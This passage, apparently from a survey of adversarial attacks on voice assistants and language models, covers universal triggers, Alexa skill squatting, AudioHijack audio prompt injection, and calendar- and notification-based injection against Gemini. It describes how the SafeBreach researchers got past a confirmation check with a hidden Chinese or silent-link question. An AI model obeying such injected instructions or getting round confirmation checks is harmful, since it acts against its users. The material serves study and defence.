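Their second task makes it harder to tell whether the correct answer has changed. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the researchers added "nobody" to the start of the second sentence, one model labelled 99.43% of the implied sentences as contradictions. That label may be reasonable, since a reader might also take "nobody" as a denial. But "championship" denies nothing, and adding it reduced accuracy on implied sentences to below 1% on all three models tested. The researchers had used only two of those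 models to find the words, so the attack also transferred to the third.

Transfer was less consistent when models had to answer questions by selecting words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues added a trigger containing a politician's name to make models give that name as the answer to every "who" question. It succeeded 48% of the time on the original model and between 4% and 22% on three others. A trigger for "why" questions succeeded 32% of the time on the original model but 50% on one of the others. These models only selected an answer from the text and could not follow instructions hidden in it.

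A string of unrelated words is easy to notice, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can detect it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) presents triggers that look natural to people. Both kinds of trigger add visible words, so they resemble a sticker on a road sign more than the faint noise added to the panda image.

### Chatbots that react too much or too little

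An adversarial example usually tests whether a model changes its answer when it should not. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, also tested whether dialogue models fail to change their replies when they should. For example, a model should not give the same reply to "I want some coffee" and "I don't want some coffee".

They altered messages from Ubuntu support conversations and compared the models' replies with what a person had originally written. One score, called F1, measured how well the technical verbs in the two replies matched, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for one of their two models on this task:

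| Change to the messages | Should the reply change? | F1 for technical verbs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.94 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | No | 6.10 |
| Grammar mistakes added | No | 5.60 |
| Words replaced with paraphrases | No | 5.38 |
| Whole sentences paraphrased | No | 4.25 |
| Negation added | Yes | 6.06 |
| Words replaced with their opposites | Yes | 5.85 |

Paraphrasing whole sentences did the most damage, although part of the damage may be due to the software that wrote the paraphrases. People rated its paraphrases 3.26 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning, compared with 3.54 for a sample of the paraphrases it was trained on.

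Niu and Bansal conclude from the last two rows that the model ignored changes in meaning, since its score hardly moved. But its replies did change, about as much after an added negation as after a harmless swap of words. Their similarity to the replies before the change, measured with word vectors, was 0.69 and 0.71 respectively, where 1 means no difference. The stable score shows only that the new replies were no further from the original human answer. Training on altered messages improved both results, raising the score for paraphrased sentences to 5.89 and lowering the score for negated messages to 5.01.

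A second experiment gives clearer evidence that a model was ignoring language. Two copies of a chatbot each had a private list of people and had to find the one person on both lists. They could exchange messages or propose someone from their own list, and each could see the other's proposals. They succeeded in 94% of conversations. When the researchers replaced every word except the names of people, schools, companies and so on with a random one, the chatbots still succeeded 95% of the time. When every word was random, they succeeded 82% of the time, mostly by proposing one person after another.

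### Making a polite chatbot threaten its user

He and Glass used their word-by-word search to test whether a chatbot could produce replies that would be unacceptable in any conversation. They wrote 1,000 insults, threats and similar sentences, such as "I will kill you", and trained models on three sets of conversations. Two sets were mostly friendly, and the third came from film subtitles, which contain plenty of abuse.

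A chatbot can choose the likeliest word at every step or pick words at random according to their probabilities. For random choice, He and Glass counted a sentence as a hit if the model gave its words at least the average probability of words in real replies. They also ran a stricter test in which every single word had to pass. For both tests, the input had to resemble something a user might type:

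| Training conversations | Produced by choosing the likeliest words | Hit on average probability | Hit on every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu support | 0% | 49% | 9–10% |
| Telephone calls | 0% | 19–20% | 0% |
| Film subtitles | 3–7% | 59–61% | 9–10% |

These percentages are shares of the 1,000 sentences, not the chance that a user will receive a threat. For one of the Ubuntu models, the threshold was a probability of about 1 in 52 per word. "I will kill you" takes five steps, including the marker that ends the sentence, so a reply at the threshold would appear about once in 380 million attempts (52⁵). Any particular polite reply is also very unlikely, because there are many ways to answer. The models scored some threats as highly as suitable replies, but this does not show that users would often see them.

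He and Glass trace this threat to ordinary technical language, since Ubuntu users "kill" a program when they force it to stop. The model had learned only from examples of what to say, so it had not learned what to avoid.

These inputs did not have to resemble any particular original message, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. They expose outputs that are wrong whatever the input, a kind of error that image classifiers rarely make. A support chatbot should not threaten a user no matter what the user has typed, whereas the label "gibbon" is wrong only if the picture shows something else.

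### What conversation adds

Researchers can check an image classifier's answer against a correct label, but a question in a conversation may have many good answers. This partly explains why Niu and Bansal's model scored only about 6 out of 100 even on unaltered messages. A helpful reply may share no technical verbs with the one a person wrote. A low score after an attack may mean that the chatbot failed or gave a different but equally good reply. People can judge this better than a formula, although Niu and Bansal note that the people they recruited online usually lacked the technical knowledge to check advice about Ubuntu.

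Attackers may also aim for any of many different outputs. Wallace and colleagues wanted a trigger that would make GPT-2, an early text generator, write racist text after any opening. No single sentence would fit every opening, so they optimised for a range of racist statements. The trigger they made using a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one.

Errors can carry over into later turns. If a restaurant's chatbot mistakes "Thursday" for "Tuesday" in the first message, it may check tables, offer times and confirm a booking for the wrong day without making any further mistake. If each of ten turns has an independent 2% chance of going wrong and nobody corrects the errors, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

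Conversation also gives people and programs a chance to correct mistakes, which an image classifier labeling a single photograph does not have. In another version of their matching task, Niu and Bansal replaced names in the messages with misleading ones. The chatbots needed an average of 24 turns instead of 16, but still found the right person 77% of the time.

All these dialogue experiments used small models from 2018 or earlier, and He and Glass gave their models only the previous sentence as context. The failure rates therefore do not indicate how often current chatbots make the same mistakes.

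### Voice apps with confusable names

An attacker can also exploit the mistakes a voice assistant makes in recognising ordinary speech. Amazon lets other companies build voice apps for Alexa, called skills, which users open by name. Alexa enables a skill automatically when someone asks for it, so the user doesn't have to install it first (*SkillFence*, 2022). In skill squatting, an attacker publishes a skill whose name Alexa is likely to confuse with another skill's name.

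Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, looked for words that Alexa regularly confused with others. They played Alexa recordings of 188 words by 60 American speakers, 50 times each, and it transcribed 68.9% correctly. For 24 words, Alexa was wrong more than half the time and usually made the same mistake. Eight of these mistakes were between words that sound identical, such as "sail" and "sale", and another ten were between words that differ by a single speech sound, such as "coal" and "call".

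The researchers then created 27 pairs of private test skills and tried them with speakers whose recordings they had not used to choose the names. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 pairs, and more than half the time for 18. Requests for "Coal" always opened "Call", while "Boil" never opened "Boyle", even though Alexa had consistently transcribed "boil" as "Boyle" outside the skill test. A transcription error therefore does not guarantee that a squatting attack will work.

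Some confusions were more common among particular groups of speakers. "Pal" opened a skill called "Pow" for 65.9% of requests from speakers in the Midland region of the United States, compared with 37.7% overall. An attacker could use such differences to target people with particular accents.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, found that an attacker could also exploit polite requests. Alexa chose the skill with the longest name that matched the user's words. A skill called "Capital One Please" could therefore open when a customer said "open Capital One please". In a survey of 156 users, 64% of Amazon Echo owners said they would add "please" in this way. The attack worked for all ten skills the researchers tried on Alexa. On Google's assistant, it worked only when they misspelled the extra word, but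 then it worked for all ten.

To test the attack on real users, Zhang and colleagues published harmless imitations of a popular skill called "Sleep Sounds" and a control skill with an unrelated name. Users of one imitation, "Sleep Sounds Please", left without playing anything an average of 0.73 times each, compared with 0.11 for the control. They also asked for sounds that only the original skill offered. Many had evidently opened the wrong skill, and some noticed quickly.

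### A skill that pretends to stop

In a voice masquerading attack, a skill imitates the assistant or another skill. When the user says "stop", it may answer "Goodbye", then play silence and keep listening. Most Alexa users in the survey by Zhang and colleagues said "stop" to close a skill, but Alexa passed that command to the skill and relied on it to end the session. Only 25% of Echo users checked the device's light to tell whether the conversation had ended. The researchers' test skill could stay active on Alexa for at least 102 seconds, or indefinitely if people kept talking nearby.

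*Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019) distinguishes squatting, which exploits the way skills open, from masquerading, which exploits users' mistaken ideas about how skills close or hand over to each other. During a masquerading attack, the recogniser may transcribe every word correctly. Only the person is deceived, so masquerading is closer to a fake login page than to an adversarial example.

Checks before publication did little to prevent either attack, because a skill runs on its developer's own server and can change after approval. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a study of 90,194 skills, reports that attackers could also publish under any company's name. But there is little evidence of real attacks. In *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020), researchers made hidden changes to their own skills that went undetected for a long time, but they found no other skills in the store that did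 the same.

Google closed its platform for third-party voice apps of this kind in June 2023, so the attacks on it are no longer possible. Amazon kept skills when it launched Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on language models, in 2025. Alexa+ can consider more of a request than whether it matches a skill's name, so the success rates from 2018 are poor evidence of how well the attacks would work on it.

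### Nonsense words and misunderstood sentences

The squatting attacks depend on what users choose to say. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, instead composed commands from made-up words. Their program replaced the opening consonants of each word in a command such as "turn on light" and discarded any result that was a real English word, leaving nonsense that rhymed with the command.

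When Bispham and colleagues said the nonsense phrase "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times, it transcribed "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". They suggest that the recogniser's language model can help an attacker, because once the first made-up word has been transcribed as "turn", "on" or "off" becomes a likely next word and the sound doesn't have to match it as closely.

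The researchers needed about 2,000 attempts with audio files to find 15 nonsense versions of five commands. They combined these with 15 nonsense versions of "Hey Google" and played all 225 combinations aloud from a phone. Four worked, but not reliably when replayed. These results are far weaker than those with files, which were repeatable.

Seventeen people listened to 12 of the successful sounds. Eight found no meaning in any of them, and others heard unrelated phrases such as "hands off the yacht". But three people recognised "turn on light" in one sound. Listeners could also tell that they were hearing a voice, which might seem stranger than a burst of noise to someone alone at home.

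*The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech* (Bispham, 2020) distinguishes these from missense attacks, which hide a command in real speech that seems to be about something else. The recogniser can transcribe every word correctly, but the assistant misinterprets the sentence. Suppose an assistant treats any sentence containing "open" and "door" as a request to open the garage. A radio guest who says "her success will open the door for others" could then open the garage. People in the room would hear and understand the sentence without suspecting a command.

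The radio guest's remark would be an accident, but the same sentence would be an attack if an advertiser wrote it to open garages. Like the noise in the panda picture, it would exploit the gap between what a person understands and what the model does, but it wouldn't alter an existing input.

### When is a mishearing an attack?

Alexa once had a skill called "Phish Geek", with facts about the rock band Phish, and another called "Fish Geek", with facts about fish. Kumar and colleagues quote a review by someone who wanted to hear about the band but was told that "Some fish have fangs!" They found no clear evidence that either developer planned the confusion.

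The two names sound identical, so a recogniser cannot tell them apart by sound. A person who heard the request without any context would also have to guess. If the developer of "Fish Geek" had chosen the name to catch the band's fans, it would have been an attack, even though the sound, the transcript and the result would have been the same.

Alexa makes a real mistake when it confuses "coal" with "call", since most people can hear the difference. But a squatting skill is not an adversarial example, because it exploits an error Alexa would have made anyway and nobody has altered the speaker's words. If an attacker played a faint noise that made Alexa hear "coal" as "call", the noise would be a perturbation, and the combined speech and noise would be an adversarial example.

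A comparable case with images would be an app that identifies products from customers' photographs. A rival company could design packaging that the app mistakes for a famous brand's, without altering any of the photographs.

Intent is hard to prove from a skill's name, but some names are suspicious. Zhang and colleagues found a skill called "me a dog fact" alongside the popular "dog fact". The name makes little sense by itself, but it matches the end of "tell me a dog fact", a request the skill's developer probably hoped to intercept.

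## Hidden instructions to assistants built on language models

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a language model reads or hears on a user's behalf. For example, instructions hidden in a recorded meeting could make an assistant email the user's calendar to a stranger when the user asks for a summary. An assistant built on a language model may read its user's email, listen to recordings and operate other software, so an attacker can reach it through anything it reads or hears, whereas a skill with a confusable name can do nothing until a user opens it.

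Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) calls the use of hidden instructions "indirect prompt injection" and uses "direct" for malicious commands that an attacker enters personally. In an indirect attack, the user unknowingly delivers the instructions. Google's help page *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* describes people who receive malicious content from someone else and unintentionally refer to it in a request to Gemini, the company's assistant.

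### Jailbreaks and wrong transcripts

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do something it should refuse, so the attack usually needs little stealth.

The older white-box attacks on speech recognisers produced a wrong transcript. A prompt injection tries to change what the assistant does next, and it can succeed even if the model recognises every word correctly. If a voice in a meeting recording says "email the calendar to this address", an accurate transcript will include those words. The model makes a mistake only if it treats them as the user's request.

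An attack can be both an adversarial example and a prompt injection. For example, a faint perturbation in a meeting recording can make an assistant send an email.

An image classifier has no user request to override and can only choose a label, so an attacker cannot give it instructions. The nearest counterpart is an attack that hides instructions in an image given to a language model that accepts images. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) cites several studies of such attacks.

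### Sound to analyse and speech to obey

In the simplest voice assistants, a song goes to the music player and never reaches the software that interprets commands. An audio language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the recording as one sequence. Training teaches it to follow some parts as instructions and treat others as data, but it has to tell them apart by their content.

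Distinguishing requests from material to analyse is difficult in spoken conversation, where a single stretch of audio may contain either or both. A user might say "What does she want?" and then play a message in which a woman says "Turn off the lights". People know from the context that the second sentence is not an order to them. A model may also recognise this, but only if it interprets the situation correctly.

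In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues tested five models with four kinds of malicious audio, including spoken instructions and misleading context. The models differed considerably in how well they resisted it.

An attacker can mix a spoken instruction into a recording, but the user may hear it, and it works only on models that follow spoken instructions.

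### An attack on the model's own answer

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* describes AudioHijack, an attack that avoids both problems. The attacker can alter a recording but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. The recording might be a song or video that the user later uploads, the attacker's own voice in an online meeting, or a file that an automated assistant fetches from a web page.

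AudioHijack makes the model begin its answer with text the attacker has chosen, such as a sentence agreeing to look up the user's calendar and email the contents to someone. Because a model's first words influence the ones that follow, it then tends to carry out the task. The researchers also considered altering the recording so that its vectors resembled those of a written instruction, but they rejected this because models represent sound and text too differently for it to work reliably.

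The altered recording therefore contains no instruction that a person could find, even by listening to what the model receives. By that test, AudioHijack is an adversarial example like the panda image, except that its target is the start of an answer. The attack also worked on Qwen-Audio and Gemma-3n, which can analyse sound but do not hold spoken conversations, so it does not depend on a model mistaking a voice in the recording for its user. It is also a prompt injection, because a third party uses the recording to take over someone else's conversation.

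### Tokens, unknown requests and echoes

Some audio language models convert sound into tokens from a fixed list. For each short stretch of sound, the software picks the token whose stored vector is closest to the sound's features. For example, if the features are a single number and two tokens have the values 0 and 1, then 0.40 and 0.45 both produce the first token, while numbers above 0.5 produce the second. Most small changes to the features don't change the token, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

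AudioHijack runs the model on the real tokens, but computes the gradient as if the model had received a mixture of tokens weighted by closeness. With one simple weighting, moving from 0.40 to 0.45 lowers the first token's share from 55.0% to 52.5%, so the attacker can tell which direction leads to the second token. He and Glass's mixtures of words failed because no real word matched them, but AudioHijack uses the mixture only to guide the search and always tests the real tokens.

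The attacker's next problem is that the user could ask anything. The researchers optimised each recording over 100 example requests and tested it on 100 others, much as over-the-air attackers optimise over many rooms. They also looked at the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. When an attack failed on an unfamiliar request, the request had drawn attention away from the recording. They therefore added a penalty:

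attention penalty = max(κ − W, 0)

W is the average share of attention from the target answer to the recording, and κ is the minimum share the attacker wants. On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, recordings optimised on a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour. Optimising over many requests raised every success rate above 77%. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success rates of the single-request attack but only 1 to 14 to those of the many-request attack, so most of the improvement came from the variety of requests.

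AudioHijack hides its perturbation by changing the recording's echo instead of adding noise. It divides the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each one with its own short impulse response. These responses all start as copies of one measured in a real room, and the loss penalises changes that move the result away from natural echo. The attack then blends the edges of the pieces and restores the original loudness. AudioHijack's impulse response can change about five times a second, whereas a real room's stays the same unless something moves.

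The researchers compared the results for speech with two attacks that add noise:

| Method | SNR | Sound quality (PESQ, up to 4.5) | Intelligibility (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with a fixed limit per sample | 9.9 dB | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Noise with a penalty on its total energy | 22.2 dB | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| AudioHijack | 29.3 dB | 3.16 | 0.92 |

The comparison favours AudioHijack because its scores do not count the added echo as distortion. AudioHijack alters the audible sound of the recording, although the title of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* might suggest that it uses ultrasound.

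### Results on 13 models

The researchers attacked 13 openly available models with between two and nine billion parameters. They tried to make the models claim they could not hear, refuse harmless requests, state falsehoods, pass on malicious links, adopt a different persona or misuse tools. They counted an attack as successful if the model behaved as the attacker intended. Because that judgment could depend on how strictly the model's answer was read, they averaged the verdicts of three other language models. For tool misuse, the model had to make a working call with the right details.

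Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the misbehaviour. The attack on SpeechGPT succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time. The researchers attribute this to its list of only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in the other two models that rely entirely on tokens. With so few tokens, an attacker cannot make fine adjustments, just as they cannot change a word slightly. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test the effect of list size separately.

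Two other models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes stated the attacker's falsehood and then corrected it. An attack can therefore make a model say the chosen words without producing the behaviour the attacker wants.

Three of the models could use tools. The researchers gave them access to web search, file downloads, a calendar and email:

| Task | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
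|---|---|---|---|
| Search for something the attacker chose | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download the attacker's file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The ranges cover two versions of the target answer, one in ordinary language and one in the structured format that software uses to call a tool. The structured version generally worked better. Voxtral-Mini had a lower rate on the last task because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

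The altered recordings were normally 15 seconds long. With 10-second recordings, the attack on Voxtral-Mini succeeded at least 75% of the time for every misbehaviour, and with 7.5-second recordings it succeeded at least 63% of the time. In a longer recording, the attacker can alter just one passage. The researchers tested this on Gemma-3n, the smallest model, trying to make it answer that it could not hear anything. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording worked 97% of the time, but the rate fell to 58% for a ten-minute recording. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. Each attack took about half an hour to two hours on two data-centre graphics cards, so an attacker could prepare a recording before a meeting but could not respond to what people said during it.

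### Models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral

The researchers then sent altered recordings to three commercially hosted models. Two of these, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini, had openly available versions that the researchers could attack on their own computers. The third, Mistral's larger Voxtral Small, uses the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different language model with 24 billion parameters. These were the success rates:

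| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating falsehoods | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The attack transferred well between versions of the same model but less well to a different model. A malicious link was the hardest target for Voxtral Small, probably because one wrong character can break it. The same difficulty limited the transfer of whole sentences between speech recognisers.

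These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice, because for each misbehaviour the researchers used 50 trials that had already succeeded on their own computers. A real attacker could test a recording in advance but would not know the user's request. The tests also used the companies' programming interfaces, with tools the researchers had defined, rather than finished voice assistants. Even so, the results show that keeping the hosted version private gives limited protection when the company publishes a closely related model. The researchers reported the problem to both companies.

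### Could the model notice?

The researchers tried several defences. The simplest was a written warning to Voxtral-Mini, with examples of a normal exchange and an attack. The warning lowered the attacks' success rates by less than seven percentage points, except for attacks that made the model refuse requests or pass on links.

They also asked the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request. The check caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. The model had particular trouble with attacks that made it refuse requests or say it could not hear, presumably because a polite refusal looks like a normal answer.

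Another test compared the model's predictions before and after hiding some of the audio tokens. Perturbations tend to be fragile, so removing part of one should change the predictions. When the test was set so that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were still 21% to 36%. WaveGuard, a defence designed for speech recognisers, compares transcripts from before and after the sound is filtered or otherwise distorted. The tested models do not always produce a transcript, so the researchers had to replace this comparison, and their version did little better than guessing.

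Using the model's attention to detect attacks worked much better. AudioHijack draws attention away from the request and towards the recording. A simple classifier trained to recognise this shift caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

The second figure, 98%, depends on how common attacks are. If the test contained equal numbers of normal and altered recordings, it would mean about 1.9 false alarms for every 100 normal recordings. In a service where one recording in 1,000 carried an attack, the same detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught.

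An attacker who knew about the detector could also make the attack less conspicuous. The researchers lowered the minimum attention κ by a third, which reduced the attack's success rate by no more than ten percentage points. The detector then caught only 69% of attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The detector is still useful because evading it weakens the attack, but it would need to be combined with other defences. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the company that runs the model would have to install it.

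### Files and loudspeakers

AudioHijack requires the parameters of the target model or a closely related model, and the researchers found that it still transfers poorly between model families. They did not attack phones or smart speakers, and they report no tests with the altered recordings played aloud. A real room would add its own echoes to the artificial ones, which might disrupt the attack.

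Many of the researchers' scenarios do not involve a loudspeaker, because the user uploads a file or an agent downloads one. It is harder to judge whether the attack would work in an online meeting, because the software compresses and filters the sound. The poor results for WaveGuard suggest that simple filtering may not remove the perturbation, but they do not show that the attack would work in a real call.

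In a separate study, Sadasivan and colleagues attacked an audio language model through the air. They played adversarial noise in the background while people used the model, and the quality of its answers fell significantly. Degrading answers is a simpler goal than making a model carry out a chosen task while the recording still sounds normal.

### Simply telling the model something false

An attacker may not need a perturbation. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added a synthetic voice to the start of recordings, making a remark such as "I definitely heard a dog barking" when there was no dog. They then asked the model to describe all the sounds in the recording or to answer a leading question, such as when the dog barked. An attack succeeded if the model's answer treated the sound as real. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched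 those of people on 92.4% of a sample of 200.

The results below are for sounds that would have been plausible in the scene:

| Model | Description after the false remark | Leading question after the false remark | Leading question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 80% | 71% |
| GPT 4 Audio | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 58% | 99% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48% | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95% | 97% | 79% |
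| R1-AQA | 10% | 93% | 78% |

The last two columns show that leading questions account for most of the attack's success. The false remark raised the success rate by only 5 to 18 percentage points, but with sounds that did not fit the scene, it lowered the rate for GPT 4 Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

The first column is more relevant to an attacker who controls only the recording, because the user's question there is neutral. Its values vary widely between models, from 10% to 96%. But Seth and colleagues do not report how often the models describe the same absent sounds without the remark, so the table does not show how much of the effect came from the false claim.

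Seth and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-Omni on examples of correct and incorrect answers. For plausible sounds, this cut its error rate from 79% to 40% when only the question was leading, but only from 97% to 87% when the recording also contained the false remark. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help with leading questions and often made its answers worse.

Unlike AudioHijack, these attacks use a remark that anyone who plays the recording can hear, and making it requires no knowledge of the model. The remark is also a claim rather than an instruction. It misleads the model because the model treats what someone says about the sounds as evidence of the sounds, whereas a person would check by listening for the dog.

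### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

Written instructions can also reach a voice assistant. Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini by putting instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. An attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Some users block invitations from strangers, but that may not stop a colleague or former partner.

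Gemini has a central language model that plans each task and passes parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent fetched their titles and passed them to the central model, so the malicious title became part of the conversation.

Google had partly separated the agents, so that they did not share their working text and only the central model could start another agent. But the central model read the calendar agent's output, so the hidden instruction could influence what it did next. Nassi and colleagues wrote the instruction so that Gemini would wait to act until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks". That reply then triggered the home agent, which opened the windows or switched on the boiler.

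The security researcher Johann Rehberger first published this technique, which is called delayed tool invocation. It separates the attacker's instruction from the action, so the action seems to follow from something the user said. The attack can work even when the user says "thanks" clearly and the assistant transcribes it correctly.

Nassi and colleagues list 14 kinds of harm, including deleting appointments, revealing the user's location, leaking email subject lines and starting a Zoom video call. They demonstrated most of these on their own accounts and devices. They relied on someone else's earlier demonstration for planting lasting false information, and inferred from their own results that an attacker could also build an email worm. Their videos show that the attacks could work, but the researchers give no success rates.

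They also rated the risk to users. The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and what the user has to do. For a typical attack:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

This counts as "very likely", the highest category. The score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it. After also considering possible harm, the researchers put 10 of the 14 risks in the high, very high or critical categories. That is 71%, although they report 73%.

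With a combination of defences in place, they estimated a score of 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 that separates "unlikely" from "moderately likely". No risk then rated higher than medium. They based the score on their judgement of how much harder the defences would make an attack, not on a test, and a difference of one point in a single factor would have changed the category.

### Saying "yes" to an unheard question

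Google introduced further defences after that study. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how SafeBreach, a security company where one of the calendar researchers worked, found a way round them. The attack arrived in a notification from a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack. When the user asked Gemini to read out new notifications, the attacker's message entered the conversation as the calendar title had.

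At first, Gemini refused every attempt to make it open the window when the user later said "yes" or "thanks". But it opened the window if it first asked "Do you want to open the window?" and the user said "yes". From this and other trials, SafeBreach inferred that a security check compared Gemini's last message with the user's reply to see whether the action made sense.

The attackers therefore needed a question that the security check would count and the user would not understand or hear. SafeBreach found two ways to do this. One was to have Gemini ask about the window in Chinese, then ask a harmless question in English. A user who knew no Chinese might take the first question for a glitch and answer the second.

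The other way relied on Gemini not reading aloud the text of clickable links it displayed. SafeBreach put the question about the window in a link's text, while Gemini said aloud that there had been an error and asked whether the user was still there. If the driver answered "yes", the written conversation showed them agreeing to open the window.

| Version | Question in the written conversation | What the user heard |
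|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | Open the window? (in Chinese) | The Chinese question, then a harmless English one |
| Silent link | Open the window? (as link text) | Only a harmless English question |
| Both combined | Open the window? (in Chinese, as link text) | Only a harmless English question |

In the silent-link version, the question appeared on the screen but was not spoken, so only someone reading the conversation could have noticed it. A written record of the exchange can therefore look like proof of consent even though the user never heard the question. *Bad Characters* used invisible characters to exploit a similar difference between what a program processes and what a person reads, but here the difference was between the text on the screen and the audio from the loudspeaker.

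In both versions, Gemini correctly recognised the user's "yes" but applied it to the wrong question, so neither was an adversarial attack on the speech recogniser.

SafeBreach argues that voice assistants are especially exposed to such attacks because they keep a conversation going. When Gemini asks a question, it turns on the microphone and waits for a reply, which gives the attacker another chance to get a "yes". People also tend to use voice assistants when they cannot look at the phone, for example while driving.

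The company showed that it could control home devices and start a Zoom video call, though for the Zoom test it had set up the phone to redirect a trusted web address to its own server. It also made Gemini save a false name for the user and schedule a daily task that read out recent messages. These changes could persist after the conversation ended and affect the user's other devices. In another demonstration, Gemini attributed a fake message to a real contact whose name it had found among the notifications, so the attacker did not need to know the name.

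SafeBreach does not report a test with unsuspecting users. Some people might become suspicious after hearing an unexpected sentence in Chinese or an unexplained error. The silent link is harder to notice, but it still works only if the user gives the expected answer.

### How Google responded

Nassi and colleagues reported the calendar attack to Google on February 22, 2025. In June, Google described several layers of defence:

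- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other material and remove them.
- Extra instructions remind the model to carry out the user's task and ignore orders found in the material.
- Software removes suspicious links and does not display images from outside addresses.
- Gemini asks for confirmation before certain risky actions, such as deleting an appointment.
- Users receive a notice when a defence has stopped an attack.

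Google told the researchers that it had tested the defences against their original attacks and many variations. In its statement, it called their scenarios "theoretical". That understates the evidence, because the researchers had recorded Gemini operating real devices, although they had attacked only their own accounts.

SafeBreach reported the notification attack on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that improvements to its classifier had stopped it. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) adds that Google made the change on its own servers and that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks.

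The notification attack exposes a weakness in confirmation as a defence. Voxtral-Mini tended to ask before sending an email, which protected users from some AudioHijack attacks, and Nassi and colleagues recommended confirmation for risky actions. But confirmation is useful only if users hear and understand what they are approving. If the language model writes the question, an attacker who has influenced the model may be able to reword or hide the question.

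SafeBreach regards the underlying design as flawed because a single model still receives both trusted instructions and untrusted material. In Google's more recent account, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) also writes that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google's security team collects new attacks, generates variations of them and uses these to retrain its classifiers and Gemini itself. The team can respond faster by changing fixed rules about confirmation, links and which tools can follow one another, since this requires no retraining. Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful but gives no figures.

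## What the attacks mean for users of voice devices

When Nassi and colleagues opened windows with a calendar invitation, they did so only on their own accounts and devices. The argument that such attacks endanger ordinary users rests on four premises:

1. The attacker's sound or text reaches the device.
2. The system takes it as a command.
3. The command has a serious effect without further checks.
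4. The user does not notice in time to undo it.

An attack does harm only if a device hears the command and obeys it, the command does something serious, and the owner misses it. Suppose a song with a hidden command plays in a million homes. If 10% of them have a device within earshot, 1% of those devices obey, 20% of the obeyed commands do something serious and half of the owners miss it, the attack harms 100 homes. These percentages are invented, but the example shows how an attack can pose a tiny risk to each owner and still be worth an attacker's effort.

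Some attacks can reach a voice device easily. The calendar attack needed only the victim's email address, and sound from a television can reach any device in the same room. Ultrasound and laser attacks are harder because the attacker usually needs equipment nearby or a clear line of sight to the microphone.

The second premise is much weaker for hidden sounds, because commercial assistants ignored most of the adversarial recordings Wang and colleagues played to them.

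### The doll's houses and the Whopper

Ordinary speech has set off devices in many homes at once. In January 2017, a television station in San Diego reported that a six-year-old girl in Texas had ordered a doll's house through her family's Amazon Echo. A presenter repeated the girl's request on air, and viewers told the station that their own Echos had then tried to order doll's houses. It is unclear how many orders went through, if any.

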